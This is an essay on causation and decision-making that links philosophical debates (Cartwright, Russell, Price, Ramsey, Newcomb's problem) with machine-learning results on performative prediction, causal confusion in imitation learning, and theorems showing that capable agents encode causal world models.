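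Checking the model's calibration would reveal the change. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 40 per cent of the patients given a 40 per cent chance of survival survive. After the hospital withholds treatment, only 10 per cent of them do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start to act on it is useless for their decisions, because its use has not changed the outcomes. This holds when the model is used to improve the outcome it predicts. When a decision is not meant to change that outcome, as with carrying an umbrella when rain is forecast, we would expect outcomes to stay the same. The model can still be useful in such cases, for example by helping a patient avoid a futile operation.

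Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave the general phenomenon its name in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if acting on it influences the outcome that it is meant to predict. Write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people use a model with parameters θ. In ordinary machine learning, the data have one distribution whatever the model. Here the model affects its own test, and its error, called the performative risk, is

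PR(θ) = E[loss(Z; θ)], with the data Z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively stable if it is the best available predictor of the data that its own use produces. Repeatedly retraining on fresh data leads to a stable model under certain conditions, chiefly that the data do not shift too much when the model changes.

In the radiotherapy example, making the model stable would hide the harm done by the hospital's policy. Suppose the hospital notices the poor calibration and retrains the model. The new model predicts a 10 per cent chance of survival for the fast group, the hospital continues to withhold treatment, and 10 per cent survive. The model is now stable and perfectly calibrated, but 15 more of every hundred patients in the fast group die than under the old policy. Collecting more records under the new policy would not reveal this. The hospital would have to treat some of the fast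 group again, or learn the effect of radiotherapy from another source.

### Restricting predictive models to umbrella decisions

A predictivist can accept all of this and claim only that prediction is enough when the action does not affect the outcome. They would say the pneumonia and radiotherapy models went wrong because people used them for decisions where the action does affect the outcome. This seems right to me, but it requires a way to tell the two kinds of decision apart.

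Whether accurate prediction is enough depends largely on what the model predicts. An evacuation order does not affect where a hurricane comes ashore, so officials can safely use a model of the storm's path to decide whether to issue one. A model trained to predict hurricane deaths is not safe for this purpose, because evacuations prevent deaths. If it was trained on data from towns that had always evacuated in time, it might rate those towns as safe, which would wrongly imply that they do not need to evacuate.

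People's reactions to a prediction can also change the outcome. Traffic, unlike rain, changes when thousands of drivers avoid a road because of a forecast. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a similar problem in law enforcement, where people change their behaviour when regulators or police change the algorithms they use to decide where to focus.

An experiment can help where these questions leave doubt. Suppose a hospital shows the model's predictions to doctors for a randomly chosen half of patients and hides them for the rest. If patients with the same predicted risk fare differently in the two halves, acting on the predictions changes the outcome. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, since some patients may gain while others lose, or doctors may have ignored the predictions. Checking calibration after a model comes into use is easier than running an experiment, but calibration can fail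 for unrelated reasons, such as a new strain of a disease.

The restricted view still needs some causal knowledge, because "this action does not affect the outcome" is a causal claim that accurate forecasts cannot establish. The predictivist therefore partly concedes Nancy Cartwright's argument that we need causal laws to tell effective strategies from ineffective ones. In many cases, though, little causal knowledge is needed. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know that umbrellas don't influence rain, but nothing else about what causes weather. Even a modest effect of the action on the outcome may not matter. If joint replacement changed the riskiest patients' death rate of 43.5 per cent by one or two percentage points, the case for postponing their operations would be much the same.

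By contrast, a robot that plans with a learned world model chooses each movement to change what its camera will see next, so nearly everything it needs from the model is in the causation term.

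## The view that action requires true causes

A robot that plans its movements apparently has to be right about what causes what. The philosopher Cartwright (1979) gave the classic argument for this view in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, starting with a letter she received advertising life insurance.

### Insurance, malaria and smoking

TIAA, a company that insures college teachers, sent the letter. The company wrote that its policyholders live longer on average than customers of ordinary insurers, but admitted that buying a policy would not make her live longer. Her other example was malaria. In her account, French canal builders in Central America discovered that spraying oil on the swamps stopped the disease from spreading, while burying contaminated blankets did not.

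Cartwright argued that these were discoveries of fact, and that oil would have worked whatever the builders believed or wanted and whatever it cost. An effective strategy, in this sense, brings about its goal rather than merely accompanying it. She claimed that the difference "depends on the causal laws of our universe, and on nothing weaker".

A law of association is weaker than a causal law because it states only how often two things go together. Bertrand Russell held that laws of association are the only laws, and that nobody can derive causal principles from them. Cartwright agreed that nobody can derive them this way, but held that we need causal laws.

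The simplest way to judge actions by associations alone is to call an action effective if the goal is more probable given the action. The TIAA letter is a counterexample, since long life is more probable given a policy, but buying a policy does not lengthen life. An obvious repair is to compare people who are otherwise alike, but then we must decide which similarities matter.

Suppose that smoking causes heart disease, exercise prevents it, and smokers happen to exercise more. In this example with invented numbers, half the population smokes, and 80 per cent of smokers and 20 per cent of non-smokers exercise. The table gives the share of each group that develops heart disease.

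| | Smokers | Non-smokers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercisers | 10% | 5% | 9% |
| Non-exercisers | 30% | 20% | 22% |
| Whole population | 14% | 17% | 15.5% |

Smokers have more heart disease than non-smokers among both exercisers and non-exercisers, yet they have less in the population as a whole. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs here because most smokers exercise, and exercisers have less heart disease.

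Cartwright proposed that a cause must raise the probability of its effect in every population that is uniform in all the other causes. In symbols, C causes E if and only if

P(E | C, K) > P(E | K) for every K,

where each K is one complete combination of the other factors that cause or prevent E. The combinations leave out factors that lie on the path from C to E. If smoking harms the heart by damaging arteries, for instance, comparing smokers only with non-smokers whose arteries are equally damaged would hide the harm.

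The word "cause" appears on both sides of this condition, because we need to know the other causes of heart disease to form the groups. So the condition links causes to probabilities but doesn't define either in terms of the other. Some sets of probabilities fit only one set of causal laws, but in general two worlds could share every law of association and still have different causal laws, as the pressure and barometer models do.

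We cannot avoid this by holding everything fixed. The University of California, Berkeley, rejected a larger proportion of women than of men who applied to its graduate school. When researchers looked at the 85 departments separately, they found that most admitted women at about the same rate as men or a higher one. The overall gap arose because women tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants. People accept this as a defence against the charge of discrimination, but they would not if the gap had disappeared only when the researchers sorted applicants by how well they roller-skated. Cartwright's explanation is that applying to a crowded department causes rejection and roller-skating doesn't.

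Cartwright's rule may not support sorting by department in this case. If being a woman influences which department a person applies to, the department lies on the causal path from sex to rejection, and under the rule we should not hold it fixed. We would then sort by department to find out whether departments treated women worse, and use the overall figures to find out whether women ended up worse off. Either way, the choice between the two calculations depends on a causal claim.

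For decisions, she averaged over the groups. An action S is an effective strategy for a goal G if

Σ P(G | S, K) P(K) > Σ P(G | K) P(K),

where the sums run over all the combinations K that the situation leaves open. Take someone from the table who has not decided whether to exercise. Half the population exercises, so the probability of heart disease with smoking is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.20, compared with 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.155. Smoking raises the risk, although smokers in the population have a risk of only 0.14. If exercise is the only common cause to worry about, 0.20 is also what Pearl would write as P(heart disease | do(smoking)).

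Every number in this calculation is an ordinary frequency. Causal laws affect only the choice of groups, but a different choice can reverse the answer. Cartwright concluded that if there is a fact about which strategies work, there must also be a fact about which causal laws hold.

She considered the objection that finer groups do no harm, and that roller-skating would matter only by accident in a limited sample. She replied that such misleading correlations can be stable over time and across random samples, and can pass any statistical test we are willing to demand. Anyone who calls them false needs a reason that does not rely on causes.

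### Hoefer's reply and Cartwright's second thoughts

Humeans, named after the philosopher David Hume, hold that causation consists only of patterns in what happens. They can accept that we need causal knowledge to choose the right groups, but they reject the further claim that causal laws must be something extra in the world that the full pattern of events does not determine.

Hoefer (2003), in *Humean Effective Strategies*, argued that Cartwright's own later notion of a nomological machine explains effective strategies better than causal laws do. A nomological machine is an arrangement of parts stable enough to produce a regular relation between input and output. For example, oil on a swamp stops malaria because mosquito larvae breathe at the surface and mosquitoes carry the disease. Hoefer thought that once we can describe such an arrangement, we do not need to treat causal laws as metaphysically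 basic, at least for this purpose. The reply also needs probabilities that a Humean can accept, and Hoefer (2007), in *The Third Way on Objective Probability*, defended an account on which all actual events, taken together, fix the objective chances.

The central question is whether we can describe the arrangement without causal words. "The oil suffocates the larvae" is a causal claim, so a Humean has to restate it as further patterns among oil, air and larvae. Cartwright could then ask which of these patterns to rely on, and the problem of choosing groups would return on a smaller scale. The two sides disagree about what makes a strategy effective, but they agree that spraying oil works and that buying insurance does not lengthen life. A planner that cannot distinguish the effective strategy from the ineffective one therefore has a mistaken structure, whichever side is right.

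Thirty years after her original paper, Cartwright called its argument "badly flawed" in her lecture *How To Do Things With Causes* (2009), though she still thought its conclusion correct. She had used a test for whether A causes R as if it predicted what would happen when somebody introduces A. The test holds all other causes of R fixed, which people acting on causal knowledge rarely manage to do.

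California, for example, quickly cut class sizes across the whole state because smaller classes improve reading. Halving class sizes doubles the number of teachers and classrooms schools need, and there weren't enough of either. Poor teaching and poor facilities offset the benefit, and reading scores did not rise as hoped.

Acting can also break a causal law. For example, winding up a toy soldier makes it march, but not if someone winds it too tightly. And most causal laws hold only where there is a suitable machine. Pressing a car's accelerator makes the car speed up, but pressing a randomly chosen lever almost never moves the object it sits on. Cartwright now held that causal laws are not an especially good guide to action, and that planners need to understand the arrangement that supports them. Someone relying on a learned world model therefore needs its causal arrows to be correct and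 to remain correct while the system acts on them.

Economists know a version of this problem as the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas. He argued that a government cannot rely on even well-established economic regularities to set policy, because they arise from the decisions of people who respond to policy. In the standard example, past records show that unemployment is lower when inflation is higher, so a government might raise inflation to create jobs. But workers and firms would come to expect higher prices and set wages accordingly, and the extra jobs would disappear. A model fitted to the old records could be accurate until the government used it to set policy. Lucas proposed modelling what people's decisions depend on, namely their preferences, the available technology and how they form expectations.

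### An imitator that brakes because the brake light is on

Machine-learning researchers met the same difficulty in imitation learning, which trains a network to predict what an expert does from what the expert sees. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), by Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine, gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In recordings of a human driver, the light is an excellent predictor of braking, because a driver who is braking will usually still be braking a moment later. A network can therefore predict the driver's braking well from the light alone, without using the view of the road.

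When this network drives, nobody else presses the brake, so the dashboard light stays off and the car does not stop for pedestrians. If the researchers cover the dashboard, the network has to learn from the road and drives better, even though it has less information. Testing it on more recordings of the human driver would not reveal the fault, just as accuracy on hospital records did not reveal the fault in the pneumonia model.

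They reproduced the effect in video games by displaying the player's previous move on the screen. To fix it, they trained a network that could act on many guesses about which inputs cause the expert's behaviour, then chose among the guesses by letting the network act or by asking the expert what to do in selected situations. Both methods provide information that the original recordings lacked.

This example shows that one kind of system can fail because it lacks causal knowledge, but not that every system without such knowledge must fail. Many AI systems adapt to new conditions although nobody gave them a causal model. Perhaps some other tendency, such as a preference for simple patterns, is enough for this.

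### A theorem about robust agents

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that a model that doesn't capture the true causes is not enough if the agent has to cope with a sufficiently wide range of changes. They describe an environment as a set of variables joined by a true causal graph, with a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes. An agent sees some of the variables and makes one decision. Its payoff depends on the decision and on some of the variables, which the agent may or may not see. The agent's regret is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best possible.

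They then change the conditions through local interventions. A local intervention sets a variable to a fixed value, or transforms it by a rule that ignores all other variables, such as adding 2 or swapping "on" and "off". They also allow mixtures, in which one intervention happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent is told which change has occurred but cannot practise under the new conditions.

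The theorem relies on two further assumptions:

- The decision does not influence any of the variables that affect the payoff. Labelling a photograph meets this condition, because the label does not alter what is in the photograph.
- The best way to decide depends on how probable the different states of the environment are. Otherwise the agent could adapt without knowing anything.

Under these assumptions, if an agent decides optimally under every mixture of local interventions, its decisions determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that directly or indirectly affects the payoff. This holds for almost all environments. The exceptions require finely tuned parameters, such as when a variable changes an outcome's spread but not its average, and only the average matters for the payoff.

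#### Reading the probabilities off a sailor's choices

The proof finds the point at which the agent's best choice flips. We can follow it with the barometer. Suppose a sailor decides each morning whether to sail. Sailing is worth 1 on a calm day and −3 in a storm, and staying in harbour is worth 0. If a storm has probability p, sailing is worth

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−3) = 1 − 4p,

so the sailor should sail when p is below 0.25.

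We know these payoffs and want to find p = P(storm | do(barometer low)). We tell the sailor that someone will hold the barometer needle down, and ask them to decide whether to sail without looking at it. An optimal sailor stays in harbour, which shows only that p is at least 0.25. This is true both in the pressure model, where p is 0.31, and in the rival model, in which the barometer causes storms and p is 0.66.

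Now mix in a second intervention that pushes the decision the other way. With probability q someone holds the needle down, and with probability 1 − q something guarantees a calm day. Sailing is then worth

q(1 − 4p) + (1 − q) = 1 − 4pq.

The sailor sails when q is 0, stays when q is 1, and switches at q = 1/(4p). If we ask the sailor about many values of q and the switch comes at 0.81, then p is 0.31. A sailor who acted on the rival model would switch at 0.38.

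We repeat the procedure with the needle held high. An optimal sailor flips at 0.81 again, so the position of the needle makes no difference to storms. To recover a whole graph, Richens and Everitt fix all but one of the variables in various combinations and see which of them affect the remaining one. They start with the variables that affect the payoff directly and work backwards, solving for one unknown at each step. Here, we would first find that storms follow low pressure with probability 0.8 and normal pressure with probability 0.1. Then we would let both the pressure and the storm vary naturally, find that storms come with probability 0.31, and solve 0.8r + 0.1(1 − r) = 0.31 to get the probability of low pressure, r = 0.3.

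Real agents are not optimal, so a further theorem allows for regret of up to δ. Near the flip, the two options are worth almost the same, so a sailor who chooses the worse one loses little. If we know only that the sailor's regret never exceeds 0.1, the flip could come anywhere from about 0.73 to 0.89, and we would infer a p between 0.28 and 0.34, which still rules out 0.66. When the regret is small, the error grows in proportion to it, and causal links weaker than the error cannot be detected.

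Conversely, someone with the correct causal model can find the best decision under any of these changes, for any payoff that depends on the modelled variables. A slightly inaccurate model leads to slightly worse decisions. Richens and Everitt conclude that learning to adapt to such changes is equivalent to learning a causal model. They also tested their procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, to measure how the accuracy of the recovered graph depends on the agent's regret.

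#### Umbrella decisions under changed conditions

This result is compatible with the previous section. Sailing does not affect the weather, so the sailor faces what Kleinberg and colleagues would call an umbrella problem, for which an accurate prediction is enough. But the prediction has to be accurate under the conditions in which a person decides. Once someone tampers with the needle, experience with an untouched barometer no longer provides such a prediction, and the sailor needs to know why low readings went with storms.

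Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor can't experiment on the patients to learn what their symptoms now mean, so to judge their risks well, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms. A medical AI that matched the doctor's performance across all such changes would need similar knowledge.

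The theorem also implies that if a system's training data leave the causal structure undetermined, no method of learning from those data alone can guarantee good decisions under all these changes. If it could, the causal structure could be inferred from those decisions, and so from the data. The system needs additional evidence, or assumptions that happen to be right.

### Agents that pursue many goals

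This theorem doesn't cover a robot that moves objects, because the robot's decisions change the variables that matter. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents that act repeatedly. It assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent fully observes the current state, and that it can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and does not change over time.

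Here the agent faces many goals instead of many changes in conditions. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as fetching a part and then fitting it, or a choice between two sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The researchers assume that for every goal up to depth n, the agent succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, which is the chance that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The error satisfies

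|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with probability 0.3 and an agent that succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as an optimal agent, the bound is 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.03 at depth 401. Even for a poor agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal one, the bound is 0.07 at depth 901. But the bound is weak for rare events. If the transition has probability 0.01, the bound for the better agent at depth 101 is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent might treat the event as impossible.

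The proof again uses a flip in the agent's choice. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 70 per cent of the time. We ask the agent to turn left or right and then press the button 100 times. If it turns left, its goal is for the door to open at most k times. If it turns right, its goal is for the door to open more than k times. A good agent turns right when k is small and left when k is large, switching when k is about 70. Its turn shows which outcome it is better placed to achieve, before it has pressed the button.

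By contrast, Richens and colleagues proved that when an agent has only immediate goals, its choices need not put any limit on the transition probabilities, even if they are always optimal. Suppose two buttons are equally likely to open a door. Pressing either is optimal whether they work 1 per cent of the time or 99 per cent, so the agent need not know which. It needs to know that probability only when it has to compare courses of action over several steps.

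The researchers trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Even the best agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's condition. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to reach deeper goals, at roughly the rate expected from the theorem. This offers some hope that the result may apply to imperfect agents, though the environment was tiny.

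The recovered model is only partly causal, because it gives the effects of actions on the next state but need not reveal how the variables within a state affect one another. Suppose the state consists of air pressure and a barometer reading, which both change in the same time step. The transition probabilities are almost always compatible with causation in either direction. An agent could therefore achieve every goal in this environment without knowing whether the pressure moves the needle or the reverse. Richens and colleagues infer that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one.

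### Extensions in 2026

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, relaxes the condition that the agent must do well at every goal. His agent has to do well only on average, over a specified set of goals like those with the button, and it may choose at random. The argument treats each goal as a bet with two sides whose chances of success add up to 1. If the chances are ½ + m and ½ − m, and the agent picks the worse side with probability w, its regret as a share of the best achievable success is

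δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

For example, if the two sides of a bet have chances of 0.8 and 0.2, an agent with a regret of 0.15 picks the worse side a fifth of the time. An agent with low regret must therefore get lopsided bets right, but low regret is little evidence of how well it chooses when the bets are nearly even.

Nayebi's weaker condition gives a weaker guarantee. The bound on the error in the recovered model is the sum of two terms. One shrinks as the goals get longer, but the other is proportional to the agent's average regret and does not shrink. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, by contrast, an agent with a fixed failure rate yields an increasingly accurate model as its goals get longer.

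Nayebi also states that the recovered model is causal only if the agent's choice of an action counts as an intervention, so that P(next state | state, action) is close to P(next state | state, do(action)). If a hidden factor influenced both the choice and its result, the recovered probabilities would be associations like those in the driver's recordings. Even a perfect model of what actions cause generally isn't enough to answer what Pearl calls questions about imagining, for the same reason that the probabilities in the rival barometer model weren't.

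His other main addition concerns agents that see only part of their environment, a case Richens and colleagues had left open. Such an agent must remember enough to distinguish past experiences that call for clearly different bets about the future. But different hidden processes can produce the same observations for every goal up to a given length, so doing well at those goals does not reveal which process is at work. Some structure therefore stays undetermined even in a very capable agent, unless a goal depends on it.

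Alfred Harwood, Jose Faustino and Alex Altair also extended this line of work in 2026, for environments that the agent sees in full. In that setting, a counting argument shows why the theorems need so many goals. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5²⁰ possible policies that fix one action per state for a single goal, so each can carry at most 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46, bits of information. An environment of that size can have as many as 1,900 independent transition probabilities. An agent that excels at one task may therefore need to know very little about how its environment works.

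### How much the theorems establish

The theorems assume a great deal of competence. If there are ten on-off variables, and someone can leave each one alone, swap it, fix it on or fix it off, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations of local interventions before counting mixtures. The proof does not need all of them, and Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes must have learned part of the causal model. But such an agent can be wrong about the rest without doing worse under those changes. For example, a sailor who believes that barometers cause storms makes the same choices as one with the right model as long as nobody touches the needle. If someone holds the needle low, both stay in harbour. Their choices differ only when someone holds it high, and the mistaken sailor then goes to sea and loses 0.24 a day on average.

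So a mistaken causal structure must lead to poor decisions under some change that the theorem covers, but that change may never occur. Neither Richens and Everitt nor Richens and colleagues show that any AI system in use meets their conditions. Their experiments used small, randomly generated environments.

A sceptic might add that the theorem of Richens and Everitt assumes what it sets out to prove. The changes in conditions are interventions, and an agent that responds correctly to every intervention must already know a good deal about what interventions do. This objection is only partly fair, because the agent's decisions directly show only how the payoff responds to interventions. It is not obvious that they also determine the causal relations among variables the agent never sees. Richens and colleagues raise a similar worry about experiments in which researchers alter a network's internal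 state and take a consistent change in behaviour as evidence of a world model. They warn that assuming such consistency comes close to assuming a causal model at the outset.

The theorems also concern the information in an agent's policy, not how the agent works internally. An agent could satisfy the theorem by looking up the right choice for every mixture of interventions in an enormous table. An outsider could then extract the causal graph from its choices, although no part of the agent works like a model of the weather. Richens and colleagues accept that they prove a world model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. A real network could not store such a table for a large environment, so it probably has some more compact representation. Establishing that a particular network has one requires looking inside it.

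Finally, the theorems assume that the environment already has causal or transition structure. Richens and Everitt justify this with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that every statistical association is due to an underlying causal structure. Russell would have rejected that as a claim about basic physics. He could still have accepted the proof as it applies to the sailor, provided that stable rules determine what changes when someone interferes with the pressure, the needle or the storm. Those rules need not appear in the laws that govern the molecules of the air.

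## The view that causation belongs to the standpoint of an agent

Even if fundamental physics contains no rules about what would change if someone held a barometer needle down, a person reaching for the needle still has to work out what will follow. Several philosophers and physicists conclude that causes belong to the standpoint of a being that has to choose what to do. On this view, a causal structure can be useful and not arbitrary even if it is missing from fundamental physics.

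### Russell's case against causes

In his 1912 address *On the Notion of Cause, with Applications to the Free-Will Problem*, Russell argued that philosophers should stop using the word "cause". He thought that advanced sciences such as gravitational astronomy never use the principle "same cause, same effect", although philosophers supposed that science depends on it.

One of his examples was a penny in a ticket machine. A ticket usually comes out, but an earthquake could wreck the machine first, so the penny alone does not guarantee the ticket. We could add "and no earthquake" to the cause, and rule out everything else nearby that might interfere. But the complete cause would then include the whole surroundings, which will almost certainly never be in exactly that state again, so we could not use the principle to predict future cases.

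The laws of physics also seem to have no preferred direction. Suppose a billiard ball moving at 2 metres per second hits an identical ball at rest, head-on and without friction. The first ball stops and the second moves off at 2 metres per second. Newton's laws let us calculate the speeds after the collision from the speeds before it, and vice versa.

Russell argued that causes seem to fix their effects, but not the reverse, only because of how we describe the events. A man's death has many possible causes, but his drinking arsenic also has many possible effects if we describe the effect as the exact state of the world five minutes later. Russell called the supposed asymmetry "illusory", and suggested that people believe causes "operate" because they liken causes to acts of will.

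Russell did not deny that stones usually break windows. PhilPapers' *causal eliminativism* notes that he later became more accepting of causal terms in science. Philosophers now call themselves neo-Russellians if they think causation is real enough at higher levels but absent from fundamental physics.

Eagle (2007), in *Pragmatic Causation*, blames the trouble on requiring a cause to guarantee its effect. If Slim shoots Bruce dead, the shot does not guarantee the death, because Slim might have missed. But Bruce would not have died without the shot, and that dependence is closer to what we ordinarily mean by a cause. Eagle suggests that the direction of causation might come from something other than the laws, such as the growth of entropy, roughly a measure of disorder.

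### Norton's dome and Frisch's defence

John Norton renewed the criticism of causation in *Causation as Folk Science* (2003). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in Physics* describes his argument as a dilemma. If a principle of causality restricts what scientists can claim, some restriction should hold in all sciences, and Norton could not find one. If it restricts nothing, calling something a cause is an "empty honorific".

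Norton's best-known example is a small mass at rest on top of a specially shaped dome. If r is its distance from the top along the surface, Newton's second law gives, in suitable units,

d²r/dt² = √r.

The mass can stay at the top forever, since r = 0 satisfies the equation. But the equation also allows it to rest there until any time T and then slide off in any direction, with r = (t − T)⁴/144, although nothing happens at T to start the motion.

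One could reply that Newtonian physics excludes such domes because the force at the very top changes infinitely fast with distance. The philosopher James Woodward replies that causal thinking can be useful in some areas without applying everywhere. Norton partly agrees. He compares causes to caloric, the fluid that scientists once thought carried heat, but accepts that nature matches our causal expectations in suitable circumstances.

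Mathias Frisch goes further and argues that causal reasoning has a proper place in physics. When someone drops a pebble into a pond, rings spread outwards, but the wave equation equally allows rings that start at the edges and converge on a point. Frisch treats the initial conditions as the outside factors of a structural causal model, which have to be independent of one another. The final conditions are not independent, because ripples all around the pond have to be precisely coordinated, so only the forward description qualifies as a causal model.

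If starting conditions are independent, we can infer common causes from correlations. In the barometer example, if a low reading and a storm were unrelated, they would occur together with probability 0.34 × 0.31, or about 0.11. The actual probability is 0.223, and the pressure, their common cause, fully accounts for the difference.

Physicists used the same kind of inference to detect gravitational waves, as they announced in 2016. Detectors in Washington and Louisiana had picked up almost the same signal, and the physicists inferred that two black holes had collided. To derive the collision from the laws alone, they would have needed to know the exact state of a region many light years across. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they assumed that no finely coordinated wave from distant space had imitated a collision.

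Philosophers disagree about why that assumption is reasonable. Some think the independence of starting conditions is simply a fact about how our universe began, and that causal direction follows from it. Others, including Pearl, think the independence is itself a causal assumption. Either way, Frisch has a good case that physicists need causal reasoning, but he does not show that causes appear in the laws.

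### Price and Ramsey on deciding

Russell argued that physics seems to have little room for causes, while Cartwright argued that we need them to pick out effective strategies. Hartry Field thought that reconciling these views was probably the central problem in the metaphysics of causation. In his Cambridge inaugural lecture, *Where Would We Be Without Counterfactuals?*, Price looks for the answer in the situation of someone making a decision. He compares causes to locations, which still matter to people buying property even though physicists have given up absolute space.

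Russell thought that the past feels settled because we remember it. Price objects that memory does not separate past from future cleanly enough, since we remember little of the past and can predict some future events, such as eclipses. People who have not heard the result of yesterday's lottery also do not act today to make their ticket win it.

He prefers an idea that Frank Ramsey sketched in 1929. While I am deciding what to do, I treat my choice as irrelevant to the probability of anything in the past. Other people can treat the same choice as evidence about the past, and so can I later. In Ramsey's words, "my present action is an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency".

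Price calls his view causal perspectivalism. *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism* (Milburn and Shrapnel, 2020) quotes a passage in which he concludes, roughly, that B is an effect of A if, from an agent's perspective, controlling A is a means of controlling B. He supports this by imagining a region of the universe where entropy decreases toward what we call the future. Agents there would presumably deliberate in the opposite direction in time and draw their causal arrows the other way round.

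#### A hand on the barometer

The barometer example illustrates Ramsey's idea. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to push the needle down and does not know whether the pressure is low. The pressure was already set before she decided, so she treats her choice as irrelevant to it and leaves the probability of low pressure at 0.3. Her records show how often storms follow low and normal pressure, whatever the barometer reads. From these she assigns a storm a probability of 0.31, the same figure that Pearl's rule for interventions gives.

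A man who walks in and sees the low reading, not knowing that she pushed the needle, will put the probability of a storm at 0.66. Both people have reasoned correctly from what they know. Their estimates differ because he can treat the reading as evidence of a storm, whereas she knows it results from her own choice.

To get the right answer, she must treat her choice as free and also know that the reading adds no information about storms once the pressure is known. If she had no pressure records and believed that barometers cause storms, she could treat her choice as free and still arrive at the wrong answer, 0.66. So even if causal claims depend on a perspective, an agent can get them wrong.

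### Evidential decision theory

Richard Jeffrey, the source of the barometer example, worked out a theory of choice in the 1960s that tries to do without causes. Evidential decision theorists judge an action by how good the news would be that one had chosen it. The value of an action a is

V(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × value of the outcome,

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. Causal decision theorists replace P(outcome | a) with P(outcome | do(a)).

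In the simple barometer case, an evidential theorist can avoid the mistake of using 0.66 by conditioning on "I pushed the needle down", which is more specific than "the needle is low". If people push needles without regard to the weather, storms come on 31 per cent of the days when someone pushes one. The theories disagree only if a choice is evidence about something it does not affect.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that falling pressure makes people's joints ache, so that they ache on 60 per cent of low-pressure days and 10 per cent of other days. People push the barometer's needle on half the days when their joints ache, and never otherwise. They therefore push it on 30 per cent of low-pressure days and 5 per cent of other days. Storms occur on about 60 per cent of the days when someone pushes the needle and 27 per cent of the days when nobody does. An evidential theorist who wants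 good weather seems obliged to leave the needle alone, although pushing it has no effect on the weather.

Defenders answer that an agent usually knows what is tempting her. If her joints ache, the probability of a storm is already 0.60, and it stays at 0.60 whether or not she pushes the needle. She learns nothing new about the storm from her choice, so she has no reason to avoid pushing it. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, because the agent can feel the influence on her choice, like a tickle.

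The defence fails if she cannot detect the influence. Suppose low pressure affects her mood without her noticing, and makes her push the needle just as often as before. She would treat her choice as free and expect storms on 31 per cent of days whether or not she pushed. She would be right to conclude that pushing is harmless, but her forecast would be wrong, because storms would come on 60 per cent of the days on which she pushed.

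Evidential theorists have a stronger case in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick made famous. A person can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if they expected the person to take only that box. Otherwise the closed box is empty. Evidential theorists take one box, because people who do so receive $990,000 on average, while people who take both receive $11,000. Causal theorists take both, because the $1 million is already there or not, and the second box adds $1,000 either way. Philosophers still disagree about this case. It challenges Ramsey's principle, because the chooser has excellent evidence that the choice indicates what the predictor did.

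### A physical model of a causal agent

If causal direction comes from agents, we need to explain why agents can affect only the future. In *Agency in Physics*, Rovelli (2020) thinks that physicists call something an agent when they leave out the physical links that led it to act. For example, wind that pushes air down a mountain compresses and heats it, just as a person with a piston might. In a collision between two balls, he finds nothing in the process itself that makes the later motion the effect, and he thinks we call it the effect because we take the past as given.

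But Rovelli does not think that this explains our own ability to choose between futures. Choosing one of N options creates log₂ N bits of information, and he argues that entropy must increase to compensate. His simplest agent is a hot object that occasionally passes heat to one of N parts of a cooler world. The parts are equally warm until the contact makes one warmer than the rest. The agent could not make this choice if it were no hotter than the world.

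Milburn and Shrapnel describe a fuller agent with sensors, actuators (the parts that act on the world), a memory that records what both have done, and a learning system that finds patterns in these records. It also needs a supply of usable energy to work reliably.

In the model, a sensor is a device with a low-energy and a high-energy state. It is normally in the low state, and an external trigger does work on it, raising it to the high state. An actuator is normally in the high state and does work on the world as it drops to the low one. Noise can flip either device in error. If the equations run backwards in time, a sensor becomes an actuator and vice versa. The model thereby gives causal relations a direction, from what the actuators do to what the sensors register.

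In the main example, an agent fires particles at a hill. Low-energy particles roll back, while high-energy ones go over the top and never return. At first the agent fires both kinds equally often. Its memory records each particle's energy and whether the particle came back, and its learning system receives a reward for each return. The agent learns to fire mostly low-energy particles, and in doing so learns that low energy brings particles back. An observer who could not read the agent's memory would see only that less heat was reaching the far side of the hill, and could describe this without mentioning causes.

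The agent can also learn more complicated relations. Suppose it has two on-off actuators and one on-off sensor. There are 16 possible rules connecting them, such as "the sensor comes on if exactly one actuator is on". A standard result in learning theory gives the number of trials N that it needs:

N ≥ (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + ln 16).

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, N is 148. If a rule fits 148 randomly chosen trials, the agent can be 99 per cent confident that the rule fails in no more than 5 per cent of cases. This assumes the trials are free of errors.

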